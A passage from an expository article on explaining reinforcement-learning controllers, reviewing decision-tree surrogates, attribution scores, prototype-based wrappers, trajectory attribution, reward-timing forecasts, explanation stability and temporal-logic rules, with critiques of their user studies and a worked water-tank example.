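The first state appears about 30 times as often in the sample as the second, so the tree is much more likely to choose correctly there. Oddly, the weight depends on the worst mistake rather than the likely one. At step 5, a tree would be more likely to choose "half open", which loses 6, than "shut", which loses 30.

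Bastani and colleagues also show that judging imitators of a network by fidelity, measured by counting disagreements, can favour a useless one. In a task they construct, one imitator disagrees with the network in a fraction of states that shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer, yet it gets no reward. Another imitator of the same network gets almost the full reward despite disagreeing in a substantial fraction of states.

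VIPER's trees achieved perfect scores on pole balancing, on a toy version of Pong, and on the Atari version with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth the size of DAgger's. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can verify them. On the toy game, their checker found a case in which the tree would lose, and they fixed it by making the paddle slightly longer. A tree with hundreds of nodes is easier for a program to check than for an operator to understand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also argues that VIPER's trees don't balance size and performance as well as they could. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) says that trees of this kind perform poorly when no tree can approximate the network well.

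Bastani and colleagues intend the tree to take over control from the network. The tree is then a readable policy, and proofs about it apply to the controller. If the network stays in control, the tree is a surrogate, and those proofs don't apply to the network.

### SILVER, ReShap and what their participants understood

Some recent methods combine attribution with a surrogate model. Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER in 2025 for controllers with two actions. Qian and Zhao extended it to Atari games in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2026). Their program condenses each screen into 16 numbers, scores how much each number contributed to the action, and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For every pair of clusters, it finds a state on the boundary and records the action the controller would take there. It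 then trains a surrogate on these states and actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the surrogate is trained on only 36 states.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) presents a successor of the same name, which drops the boundary states and trains on every state the controller visits in 1,000 games. Its decision trees earned almost the same reward as two of the three Ms. Pac-Man controllers. The third controller took the same action at every step, so any surrogate could copy it.

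The results on Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, are harder to interpret. For one controller, the tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the controller's return. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the controller. But a surrogate that earns nearly twice the controller's return doesn't reproduce some of the controller's faults, so it can't explain them to a supervisor, who needs to know about them most.

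Both papers include a study with people, and the designs are nearly identical. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and the ReShap study had 50 participants. Each participant received a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and had to work out the tree's action in each state. The researchers measured accuracy and response time, and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

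Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding, but their study has no comparison group without the tree, so it can't show an improvement. The ReShap study has no such group either. Qian and colleagues publish the answers, times and ratings as charts and don't state an overall accuracy.

The task requires little more than comparing numbers. One of the ReShap questions gives a value of 6,187.5 for feature 2, 765.0 for feature 4 and 6,892.5 for feature 12. The tree in Qian and Zhao's paper first checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.7, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.6. All three are true, so the answer is action 7. A participant can get this right without knowing what the features mean, and both papers acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning. The tree printed in the ReShap paper begins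 with a test of feature 13, which the questions don't mention, so the 50 participants probably worked with the older tree.

The task also tests whether people understand the surrogate, not the controller, because the correct answer is whatever the tree outputs. Someone who followed the Lunar Lander tree perfectly would still be wrong about the controller in 22% of states. Even the 22% figure is optimistic, because the ReShap paper reports fidelity and return for the full trees but prints them with only three levels of questions. To test whether people understand the controller, the researchers would have to show them the surrogate and score their answers against what the controller does.

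### What can attribution scores explain?

Rudin criticises saliency maps because they show where a network is "looking" but not how it uses that part of the image. In one of her examples, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested saliency maps on Atari controllers in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). They found that researchers' interpretations of the maps were often subjective and impossible to refute, so they turned some of them into predictions and altered the games to check them. In Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. People had taken bright patches around a tunnel in the wall as a sign that the controller had learned to aim for tunnels. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, which put the tunnel on the other side. The interpretation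 implied that the bright patches would move with the tunnel, but they did not. The team concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about a controller but can't confirm them.

Since then, many researchers have turned to Shapley values, which come from game theory and often describe named quantities instead of pixels. The idea is to reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much each changes the expected action, and average over all the possible orders. Take step 5 of the tank run, where the valve is fully open:

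- The average opening over all ten steps is 55%.
- If we first reveal that the inflow is high, the average over the matching steps rises to 87.5%, a gain of 32.5. Revealing that the level is between 55% and 70% then raises it to 100%, a gain of 12.5.
- If we reveal the level first, the average rises to 75%, a gain of 20. Revealing the inflow then adds 25.

The inflow's score is 28.75, the average of 32.5 and 25, and the level's is 16.25. An operator learns from these scores that the inflow mattered more, but not that the valve opens fully at 55% or would half close if the inflow dropped.

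These scores can also credit an input that has no effect. Suppose the network receives a signal from the lamp but ignores it. The lamp is on whenever the inflow is high, so revealing either one changes the average by the same amount. Under the definition Qian and colleagues use, the inflow, the level and the lamp would each score 15. However, named inputs make it easier to run the kind of test Atrey and colleagues proposed, such as switching the lamp by itself.

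### When a language model tells the story

Decision trees and tables of scores are hard for most people to read, so some systems use a language model to turn them into prose. This adds another post-hoc layer, which can introduce its own errors.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) answers typed questions about a learned controller for a simulated process with four connected water tanks. One language model chooses an explanation tool, such as Shapley values or a forecast of future rewards, and another describes the resulting charts in words. On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model did so 85.0% of the time without examples.

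Some questions require new code. If the user asks why the plant doesn't use a simple on-off controller, a model writes one and runs it in the simulator for comparison. The code may not match the request, so a second model checks it and a third suggests corrections. Kim and colleagues found that the corrections reduced the number of attempts and failures. They assessed the written explanations only qualitatively, so the accuracy figures measure whether the model chose the right tool, not whether the explanations were true. Newer models probably choose the wrong tool less often, but they can't correct a misleading attribution by describing it well.

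The ReShap paper contains an example of an error at this stage. One leaf of its Ms. Pac-Man tree covers 76,141 recorded states, and the controller took action 7 in 99.7% of them. In the language model's summary, the controller treats the situation as a "high-certainty scenario". But the percentage measures how consistently the controller acted, and a controller that only slightly preferred action 7 in those states could produce the same figure.

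A language model can also add a purpose that isn't in the evidence. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) approximate a controller with if-then rules and pass them to a language model. One controller balances a pendulum on a cart, and under its rules the force has the same sign as the pendulum's angular velocity. GPT-5.2 wrote that the controller opposes the pendulum's motion and drives it back upright. This may well be true, since pushing the cart in the direction of the fall can right the pendulum. But the rules include no goal, and the model could have written the same sentence from general knowledge of pendulums.

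Yin and colleagues add an optional assistant that answers follow-up questions using only the report. This discourages further invention, but the assistant will repeat any mistake in the report. TalkToAgent shows its charts beside the text, so users can compare the two. But if the attribution behind a chart is wrong, the chart and the text will agree, and both will mislead users.

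## When do examples of past situations make good explanations?

An explanation by past examples needs no written text. If a display puts step 3 of the tank run beside step 9, both with a low inflow and a half-open valve, the operator infers that the controller does the same thing in both because the situations are alike. Whether the controller works this way depends on how its engineers built the comparison.

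### How PW-Net chooses an action

PW-Net keeps every layer of a trained network except the last. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation:

1. The frozen layers, known as the encoder, turn the present state into a list of numbers.
2. For each prototype, a small trained layer turns this list into a new one, which serves only for the comparison with that prototype.
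3. The wrapper measures the distance d between the new list and the prototype and converts it into a similarity score.
4. For each action, the wrapper multiplies the scores of that action's prototypes by fixed weights and adds them up. The totals determine what the controller does.

People choose the prototypes and set the weights by hand. Training adjusts only the small layers in step 2, until the wrapper's actions match the original network's as closely as possible.

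The similarity score is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a tiny number that prevents a division by zero when the state and the prototype coincide. Suppose the tank's controller has one prototype for each valve position, and every weight is 1. At step 5, with invented distances and ε small enough to ignore, the scores are:

| Prototype | d² | Calculation | Similarity |
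|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open (64%, high inflow) | 0.25 | log(1.25 / 0.25) | 1.61 |
| Half open (46%, low inflow) | 4 | log(5 / 4) | 0.22 |
| Shut (30%, low inflow) | 9 | log(10 / 9) | 0.11 |

The valve opens fully. The half-open prototype is four times as far away as the fully open one (d is 2 instead of 0.5), but its score is only about a seventh as high, so one close match outweighs several distant ones. Kenny (2024) later replaced the prototypes with named types of situation in a wrapper called CW-Net.

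### ProtoX: scenarios from a finished agent

*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains an agent from a record of its states and actions alone, without access to the agent's network or the game it plays. From this record, *ProtoX* learns to imitate the agent by comparing each new state with prototypes that it also learns.

ProtoX uses two kinds of similarity. It learns visual similarity from sets of four game frames: a starting frame, one from almost the same moment with the same action, one from almost the same moment with a different action, and one from a distant moment. It learns to place the first two close together and the others further away. Another layer then learns from the agent's actions and may shift these positions slightly, so that states which look different but call for the same action can move closer together. Ragodos and colleagues call this scenario similarity.

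In an example from Super Mario, Mario stands in front of a pipe and the agent jumps to the right. ProtoX relates this state to three prototypes in which the agent made the same move, one at a pipe, one at a hole and one under a brick. The weighted similarities add up to a score of 27.8 for jumping right, the highest of any action.

Ragodos and colleagues define a scenario as a set of states in which the agent does the same thing for similar reasons. A record of states and actions doesn't include those reasons, so ProtoX has to infer from the frames alone that jumping over a hole to survive differs from jumping at a brick to collect what is inside, though Mario jumps in both cases. ProtoX is also a surrogate model. It can show that the agent's behaviour fits a set of scenarios, but the agent didn't use them to choose its actions.

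### What to ask of a set of examples

Anyone who has to rely on such examples, from either method, should ask four questions:

- Did the example influence the action?
- Can people see the likeness that the network uses?
- Does the set include rare situations?
- Can the user tell when no example fits?

An engineer can test whether a prototype influences a deployed PW-Net by deleting it, but this doesn't work for ProtoX, because the agent acts without using ProtoX. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, describe an agent in which each example's influence is a number. The agent stores states that its network evaluates inaccurately, each with a forecast of future reward. In a new state, it takes a weighted average of the network's forecast and the nearest stored state's forecast, giving the stored forecast more weight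 the closer the two states are. If the stored forecast is 10 with a weight of 0.8, and the network forecasts 5, the result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

After a test run, the explanation lists the stored states that had a weight above 0.5, in the order the agent used them, with the action it took each time. It therefore omits examples that barely affected the forecast. The lists are short and vary with the run. One agent that had to drive a weak car out of a valley produced two different lists because the car started in different places. Blakeman and Mareschal found that untrained agents learned faster when given such lists, but did not test whether people learned anything from them.

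Evidence on whether people see the same likeness as the network comes from image classifiers. ProtoPNet, the classifier that inspired PW-Net, compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. In a user study in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw ProtoPNet's prototypes answered 51.5% of the questions correctly, not significantly better than guessing. People who saw several pictures for each prototype, which made it easier to see what the pictures had in common, answered 62.1% correctly. In a study in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people judged whether prototypes helped to identify the class they stood for. They found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of a related classifier's prototypes fully useful.

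This may be harder with a controller, because a still picture doesn't show speed or direction. At the tank, an operator who compared only the levels would think step 6 was an excellent example for step 8, although the valve positions differ. Naming the quantities on the display helps. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, use human-designed prototypes in a controller that schedules a battery and a hydrogen store at a solar plant. An operator could compare the present electricity price and battery charge with those in the prototype, but still wouldn't know how much each counts in the distance the network computes.

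Prototypes usually show typical situations, so they can easily leave out rare ones. The tank's valve opens fully either in a surge or when the level is very high. If surges are the usual reason, a single "fully open" prototype will show a surge, and the operator will have no example of the valve opening fully at a very high level with low inflow. Clips that summarise a whole policy can also leave out rare situations.

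The controller still follows the nearest prototype when none resembles the present situation. Suppose the squared distances to the tank's three prototypes are 100, 110 and 120. The scores are then 0.010, 0.009 and 0.008, and the valve takes the position of the first prototype although none is close. If the display showed only the winning example, it would look the same as it did at step 5, so the operator needs to see the scores as well. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) presents an image classifier that abstains when it finds no relevant prototype in the picture. A valve always has some position, so a controller can't abstain in quite the same way, but it could alert the operator or switch to a safe setting.

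Even the scores can fail to reveal an unfamiliar situation, because they measure distance between the encoder's outputs. An encoder trained on clear roads may have learned nothing about obstacles, so a road with an obstacle could get the same high score as a clear one.

### Can a program choose the prototypes?

People can pick good prototypes for a racing game by looking at the screen. They can't easily do it for a simulated humanoid whose state is a long list of measurements and which has 17 controls. Vamshi and Yang therefore let a program choose:

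1. The program runs the trained network and records the encoded states with their actions.
2. It sorts the states by action. If an action has several continuous parts, the part with the largest absolute value decides the group.
3. A small network learns to rearrange the encoded states so that those in one group gather around a centre, while states that were close neighbours stay close.
4. The recorded state nearest to each centre becomes the prototype for that action.

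The prototypes then stay fixed while PW-Net trains as usual. Vamshi and Yang prefer these prototypes to the average state of each group, because outliers distort an average and a group may contain several distinct kinds of situation. For example, averaging the tank's two kinds of situation that call for opening fully would give a medium inflow, which may never occur. Their last step guarantees that every prototype is a situation the controller has been in.

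The sorting in step 2 ignores the sign of most controls, so it can put strong forward and backward pushes at the same joint in one group. This is a drawback for explanation because the group's single prototype can show only one of them.

Vamshi and Yang compared the rewards on six simulated tasks, including these four:

| Controller | Car Racing | Bipedal Walker | Lunar Lander | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
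| Original network | 219.56 | 312.32 | 214.75 | 12.07 |
| PW-Net, prototypes chosen by the new method | 220.91 | 312.10 | 218.01 | 14.96 |
| PW-Net, prototypes chosen by people or a simple rule | 220.72 | 308.27 | 216.38 | 10.72 |
| PW-Net, prototypes learned together with the policy | −10.23 | 197.85 | 131.01 | 8.64 |
| PW-Net, k-means prototypes | −1.56 | −105.68 | −423.41 | −19.47 |
| VIPER's decision tree | – | −92.36 | −423.22 | – |

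The prototypes in that row are the centres of clusters found by k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The new method performs almost as well as the original network on every task, while k-means prototypes and VIPER's trees fail badly. VIPER's result is surprising because Qian and colleagues' tree kept 45.6% of its controller's return on Lunar Lander. The controllers were different, but the gap suggests that a tree's performance depends a good deal on how engineers train it.

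The table doesn't show that prototypes have to come from this method. Nobody had picked prototypes for the task in which a humanoid has to stand up, so Vamshi and Yang compared theirs with the average state for each action. PW-Net scored 74,980 with the averages and 75,113 with the new prototypes, a difference far smaller than the margins of error, which were over 800. Learning the prototypes together with the policy can also work. Borzillo and colleagues started with k-means centres and regularly replaced each prototype with the nearest real state during training. Their wrapper scored 219.35 on Car Racing, against 218.41 for the original network.

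High rewards show that a wrapper can perform the task with a given set of prototypes, but not that anyone learns from looking at the prototypes or that the wrapper acts like the original network. In Borzillo and colleagues' tests on Pong, PW-Net chose the same action as the original network about 89% of the time. The disagreement matters only if the engineers leave the original network in control.

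### What people learned from prototypes

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, which introduced PW-Net, includes a user study with prototypes that people had chosen. In the study, PW-Net led to better task performance and better-calibrated trust than either standard explanation methods or an unexplained network. Trust is well calibrated if people rely on the controller where it does well and doubt it where it fails. Comparing PW-Net with other explanation methods is a more demanding test than comparing it only with no explanation. But the result may not hold for prototypes chosen by a program, because they could mean less to people even if the controller drove equally well.

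Vamshi and Yang tested their own prototypes on Car Racing with two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to finish the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available. Everyone rated the same 20 scenes on a five-point scale for whether the car would drive safely. The car drove safely in all ten scenes from the ordinary game and failed in all ten from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles.

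The two groups gave similar ratings on the familiar roads. On the unfamiliar roads, the group without an explanation tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the prototype group's ratings were closer to what happened. Vamshi and Yang show the ratings as charts and give no significance test. They conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures.

That would be a valuable result. If the prototypes had only made people uneasy, their ratings for the familiar roads should have fallen too. People who doubt the failures more, but doubt the safe scenes no more than before, are better at telling them apart among these 20 scenes, and their d′ would be higher.

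All the failures happened on unfamiliar roads and all the safe scenes on familiar ones, so a participant could get every scene right by asking whether it looked like the ordinary game, without knowing anything about how the car drives. The prototypes made this question easier to answer because they were pictures of the ordinary game. Suppose we count a low rating as a warning, and the prototype group warns about eight of the ten failures and one of the ten safe scenes. Its d′ is 2.12. If we add ten unfamiliar roads on which the car drives safely, and the group also warns about eight of those, its d′ on unfamiliar roads is zero.

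Being wary of anything unfamiliar is still useful to a supervisor and is probably a sound rule for many controllers. But a few random pictures of ordinary driving might teach people this rule just as well. Showing such pictures to a third group would have tested whether the choice of prototypes mattered. Including scenes in which the car fails on a familiar road would have shown whether people understood its weaknesses.

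A safety rating also doesn't show what people expect the car to do. Someone who thinks it will brake too late and someone who thinks it will turn off the road may both rate it a 2, though they would step in at different moments and in different ways.

Vamshi and Yang also asked participants how well each prototype represented its action. The program's choice and the human choice scored about the same for acceleration, and people slightly preferred the human choice for the other actions. The differences were small, so automatic selection seems an acceptable substitute where nobody can choose by hand. But the study tested only the racing game, where people can see how situations are alike. With the humanoid's list of measurements, people can't see the likeness or choose prototypes by hand.

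### Tracing an action to its training data

A prototype can influence an action as the controller takes it, but a past run can also matter because the controller learned from it. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) covers controllers that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, such as a plant's logs, and attributes their decisions to groups of those runs, or trajectories. *TREX* describes the approach as retraining smaller policies with certain trajectories left out and attributing any change in behaviour to the missing ones. If retraining without the logs of last spring's floods stopped the tank's controller from opening the valve fully at step 5, the explanation would show those logs.

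Such an explanation suits a developer or an investigator better than an operator, because it can show which data to correct or collect. It may also be too coarse. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) argue that a long trajectory can contain several distinct behaviours, so they attribute actions to shorter segments instead. Even the ten steps at the tank include a shut valve, a response to a surge and a return to normal.

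Leaving data out is harder if the controller collects its own data while it learns, because removing an early run would change all the later ones. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) proposes an attribution method for this case. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how easily such methods can appear to work. Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model during reinforcement learning, then tested whether attribution methods could find the training runs responsible. Ranking training steps by the size of the change each called for, ignoring the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three repetitions, this matched or beat the best method that took the behaviour into account. One signal held up in all three repetitions, but many other results varied between them.

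The experiment involved a language model, but chance affects retrained controllers too. A valve controller may act differently at step 5 just because its training started from different random numbers. Before an engineer attributes the change to the flood logs, it would make sense to retrain the controller several times on the complete data and see how often the action changes even with those logs included.

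Deshmukh and colleagues asked people what had influenced an agent's decisions in a simple task where it moves across a grid, then compared their answers with the method's. Participants were wrong 30% of the time on average and overlooked important trajectories, which the researchers take as a sign that people need such methods. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people.

In their reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) say that one of the original paper's main claims is that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision. That claim fits poorly with an error rate of 30%.

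The exercise also treats the method's attribution as the correct answer, so a participant who disagrees with a mistaken attribution is marked wrong. To test the explanation itself, researchers would show the trajectories to only one of two groups, then ask both groups to predict what the agent will do in a new part of the grid.

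## What makes an explanation hold together over time?

Comparing step 3 of the tank run with step 9 explains one valve opening. An operator who follows the whole run also wants to know what will happen next and when, and needs each new explanation to fit the earlier ones. A display can meet one of these needs without meeting the other. For example, it could forecast an overflow accurately but give a new reason for the valve's position at every step, or it could give the same reason throughout without forecasting anything.

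### Splitting one forecast into many

A Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't show when the rewards are due. In the VIPER example, the invented Q-values at step 5 were 10 for opening fully and 4 for opening halfway. An operator would want to know whether the gap of 6 comes from a small loss at every later step or from a likely overflow three steps ahead.

The definition of the Q-value shows how to get the timing back. Write R₀ for the reward from the present action, R₁ for the next reward and so on, and E for the average over all the ways the run could go. Then

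Q(s, a) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the rewards depend on one another. So

Q(s, a) = E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + γ²E[R₂] + …

Each term is the expected discounted reward at one future step. The terms add up to the Q-value, but the Q-value alone does not determine them.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses this result in a method called Temporal Reward Decomposition. In its example, a drone can fly down, where it collects four coins worth 1 point each, or up, where it finds a treasure worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. The discounted rewards expected at each step are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for down, and four zeros followed by 3.26 for up, which shows that the drone chooses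 the coins because they come sooner.

To produce such lists, the network needs one output for each of the next N steps and one more for everything later. A reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next action, so training compares each entry in the present list with the entry one place earlier in the next state's list. It compares the first entry with the reward that arrived. Towers and colleagues also tried training on the total alone, but the entries did not converge to the right values.

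The researchers retrained existing controllers for three Atari games, using the old controllers as teachers. In one set of runs, the new controllers scored 399 in Breakout (the teacher scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). The new Q-values were also close to the old ones. These checks test only the totals, but the method adds the timing of the rewards, and a list can have the right total with rewards at the wrong steps.

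The lists look sensible in the examples. In Space Invaders, the controller predicts a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. The training rewards in these cases are 0 or 1, so each entry (without the discount) is also the estimated probability of a reward at that step. The early peaks are sharp and the later ones spread over several steps, as they should if the distant future is less certain. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the lists for firing and for waiting differ by one early peak and one slightly later dip, and then converge, so firing now brings the reward forward and changes little else. The same team examined whether people can use such lists in its later comparison of four explanations.

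### Forecasting events

Rewards mean most to the person who designed them, but an operator would rather know the chance of an overflow. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward with any outcome the user cares about. If the outcome is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value at a future step is the probability of the event at that step.

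The program first learns running totals over one step, two steps, three steps and so on, then subtracts each total from the next. Suppose, without discounting, that the tank's expected number of overflows is 0.10 over the next three steps and 0.35 over the next four. The probability of an overflow at the fourth step is then 0.25. The program also learns totals for actions the controller would not choose, so a user can compare "fully open" with "half open".

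Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger before its fuel runs out. Every attempted move uses one unit of fuel, and one attempt in ten fails because of traffic. With 10 units left, the forecast shows a pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it shows refuelling first, between steps 4 and 12, and a pickup only from step 18. A passenger who saw only the next move might well not notice that one unit of fuel had changed the plan.

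The taxi's world is small enough to calculate the true probabilities, so this test covers the timing as well as the totals. For the controller's chosen actions, the mean squared error was below 0.0005 for every event, or a typical error of about two percentage points or less. But the largest errors for these actions ranged from 12 to 28 points, depending on the event, and for other actions they reached 78 points. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, which is fair for ordinary states. However, people tend to ask for explanations when something looks odd, and the average error is a poor guide to accuracy in those cases.

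The estimates start at zero and climb during training, and Ruggeri and colleagues noticed that nearly all the errors were underestimates. At the tank, underestimates like these would make an overflow look less likely than it is.

### CrystalBox: splitting by purpose

Engineers can also split a forecast of rewards by what each reward is for. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) does this for controllers of computer networks. One such controller picks the picture quality for each few seconds of a streamed video, and its reward combines high quality, few changes of quality and few stalls. CrystalBox forecasts each part separately as a total over the whole future, so it shows what the controller stands to gain or lose but not when.

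Patel and colleagues begin with two moments that look nearly the same, though the controller chose medium quality in the first and high quality in the second. A standard attribution method listed the same inputs as important in both. CrystalBox forecast that high quality would probably have made the video stall in the first case but not in the second. These forecasts answer an operator's question more directly than a list of inputs does.

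The method leaves the controller unchanged. A program replays logged network conditions while the controller acts, sometimes after a first action chosen to explore, and records how each part of the reward turned out. A second neural network learns to predict these results. On logs held back from training, its predictions had smaller errors than those of two methods that sampled possible futures. This was true for all three parts of the reward, for chosen and unchosen actions, and for a second controller that sets the sending rate of an internet connection. Each prediction took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 milliseconds for sampling.

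That is fast enough for live alerts. When Patel and colleagues set thresholds for long stalls and large drops in quality, CrystalBox caught most of the events with few false alarms. The sampling methods missed every long stall. They caught more of the large quality changes than CrystalBox did, but also raised more false alarms. The study included no network operators, so we don't know whether the alerts or explanations would have changed what they did.

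### A forecast is not always a reason

All three methods describe the future, and a forecast explains an action only if the controller used it to choose that action. The Atari controllers do this by picking the action with the highest Q-value, which after retraining is the sum of the list, so the explanation is pre-hoc. Many other controllers have an *actor* network, which chooses actions, and a *critic* network, which estimates future rewards and helps to train the actor. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic. Splitting the critic's estimate would show what the critic predicts, but the actor may choose an action that the critic rates poorly.

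CrystalBox's forecasts and the taxi forecasts come from separate models that learned what tends to happen under a given controller. These forecasts can be right even when the controller itself forecasts nothing. For a cloned valve controller, a separate model could correctly predict that opening the valve at step 5 will prevent an overflow. It would then be true that opening the valve fully makes an overflow less likely, but wrong to say that the controller opened it because it expected an overflow.

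Suppose a controller opens a valve because its Q-values overstate the danger of an overflow. Its mistaken forecast is the faithful explanation, and a developer needs to see it. An accurate forecast from outside the controller would show little danger and so wouldn't explain the action. But a supervisor deciding whether to step in needs the accurate forecast, so a display might reasonably show both and label each one. Both forecasts assume that the controller stays in charge, so neither applies once somebody takes over the valve.

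### Counting switches

Suppose a display gives a short reason at each step of the tank run: A for "shut because the level is low", B for "half open because the level is moderate" and C for "fully open because of the surge". A slightly unreliable program produces the labels A, A, B, B, C, B, C, B, B, B. The labels switch five times, but the valve changes position only three times, after steps 2, 4 and 7. The two extra switches come from the B at step 6, when the valve is still fully open.

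Smoothing can remove such flicker, and the table compares three methods. One fills any single-step gap between two Cs. The other two replace each label with the most common label among three or five neighbouring steps, and keep the original label if there is a tie.

| Labels | Steps 1 to 10 | Switches | Valve changes matched (of 3) | Extra switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A A B B C B C B B B | 5 | 3 | 2 |
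| Gaps in C filled | A A B B C C C B B B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Majority of three | A A B B B C B B B B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Majority of five | A A B B B B B B B B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Filling the gaps gives the right answer here, but it would also have hidden a real change if the valve had gone to half open at step 6 and back. The majority of three gives the right number of switches but puts two of them in the wrong place. The majority of five gives the steadiest display but removes the surge, which is the event the operator most needed to know about.

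All three rules also use information from later steps. At step 6, nobody knows yet that C will return at step 7, so a live display would have to lag behind the valve or correct itself afterwards. This isn't a problem for an investigator reading the log the next day.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ERI-T, one of several published measures of stability over time. It scores attributions as 1 / (1 + drift), where drift is the average distance between the explanations at neighbouring steps. We can adapt it to the labels by counting a switch as a distance of 1. The original labels have a drift of 5/9 and score 0.64. The correct labels score 0.75, and so do the wrongly timed ones from the majority of three. The labels without the surge score 0.90, and a display that showed B all day would score 1, the maximum. Wrong labels can therefore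 score as high as the correct ones or higher, so the score can't replace tests of faithfulness, which Sengupta and colleagues intend it to complement.

There is no standard measure. Work on video uses other measures, which are not comparable with ERI-T or with each other. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) uses, among other measures, the overlap between the regions highlighted in successive frames. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) adds the correlation between successive heat maps and the distance their centre moves. For controllers, it would make sense to report matched changes and extra switches separately, as in the table, because an explanation can get a better score on a single measure of stability by ignoring events.

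An extra switch is not always an error. At step 7, where the level passes 70%, an explanation could properly change although the valve doesn't move. The controller itself can also be erratic. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the actions a robot's controller plans at one moment with those it plans shortly afterwards, and adds up the differences. The total grows faster in runs that fail. If an explanation keeps switching because the controller keeps changing its plan, the switching is a useful warning that smoothing would remove.

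Another approach is to take time into account when creating the labels. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) group a running robot's states partly by what tends to follow them.

### Rules about time

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules that refer to time. Its main operators are "always", written G for globally, and "eventually", written F for finally. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time limits. One rule for the tank could be

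G(h > 70 → F[0,5](h < 60))

Under this rule, whenever the level exceeds 70%, it must fall below 60% within five steps. The run in the table satisfies the rule, since the level reaches 72% at step 7 and falls to 57% at step 9. Engineers use such rules both to constrain a controller and to describe one that has already learned its task.

Many researchers call these rules interpretable because every symbol has an exact meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made such claims, none of which had tested them on people. They then ran a test using a grid game in which a robot has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. Each participant saw a starting position and a set of rules and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

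Judging whether rules capture their purpose is harder than checking whether one run obeys them. Suppose the tank's owner wants the level to stay in a safe band and writes "always below 80%, and eventually below 50%". The run in the table obeys this rule, but so does a controller that drains the tank. A single run that obeys the rules and defeats their purpose shows that the rules are inadequate. However, the reader has to think of that run.

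The 62 participants each judged 30 cases, deciding whether the rules guarantee a win, no plan can satisfy them, or some permitted plan loses. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Picking at random among the three answers would score about 33%, but half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved every one would have scored about 50%.

People approved the rules more often than they rejected them, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. In a safety check, a bias towards approval is worse than a bias towards rejection, because the reviewer approves rules that permit an accident.

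Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were highly confident, and they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

### Would better presentation or training help?

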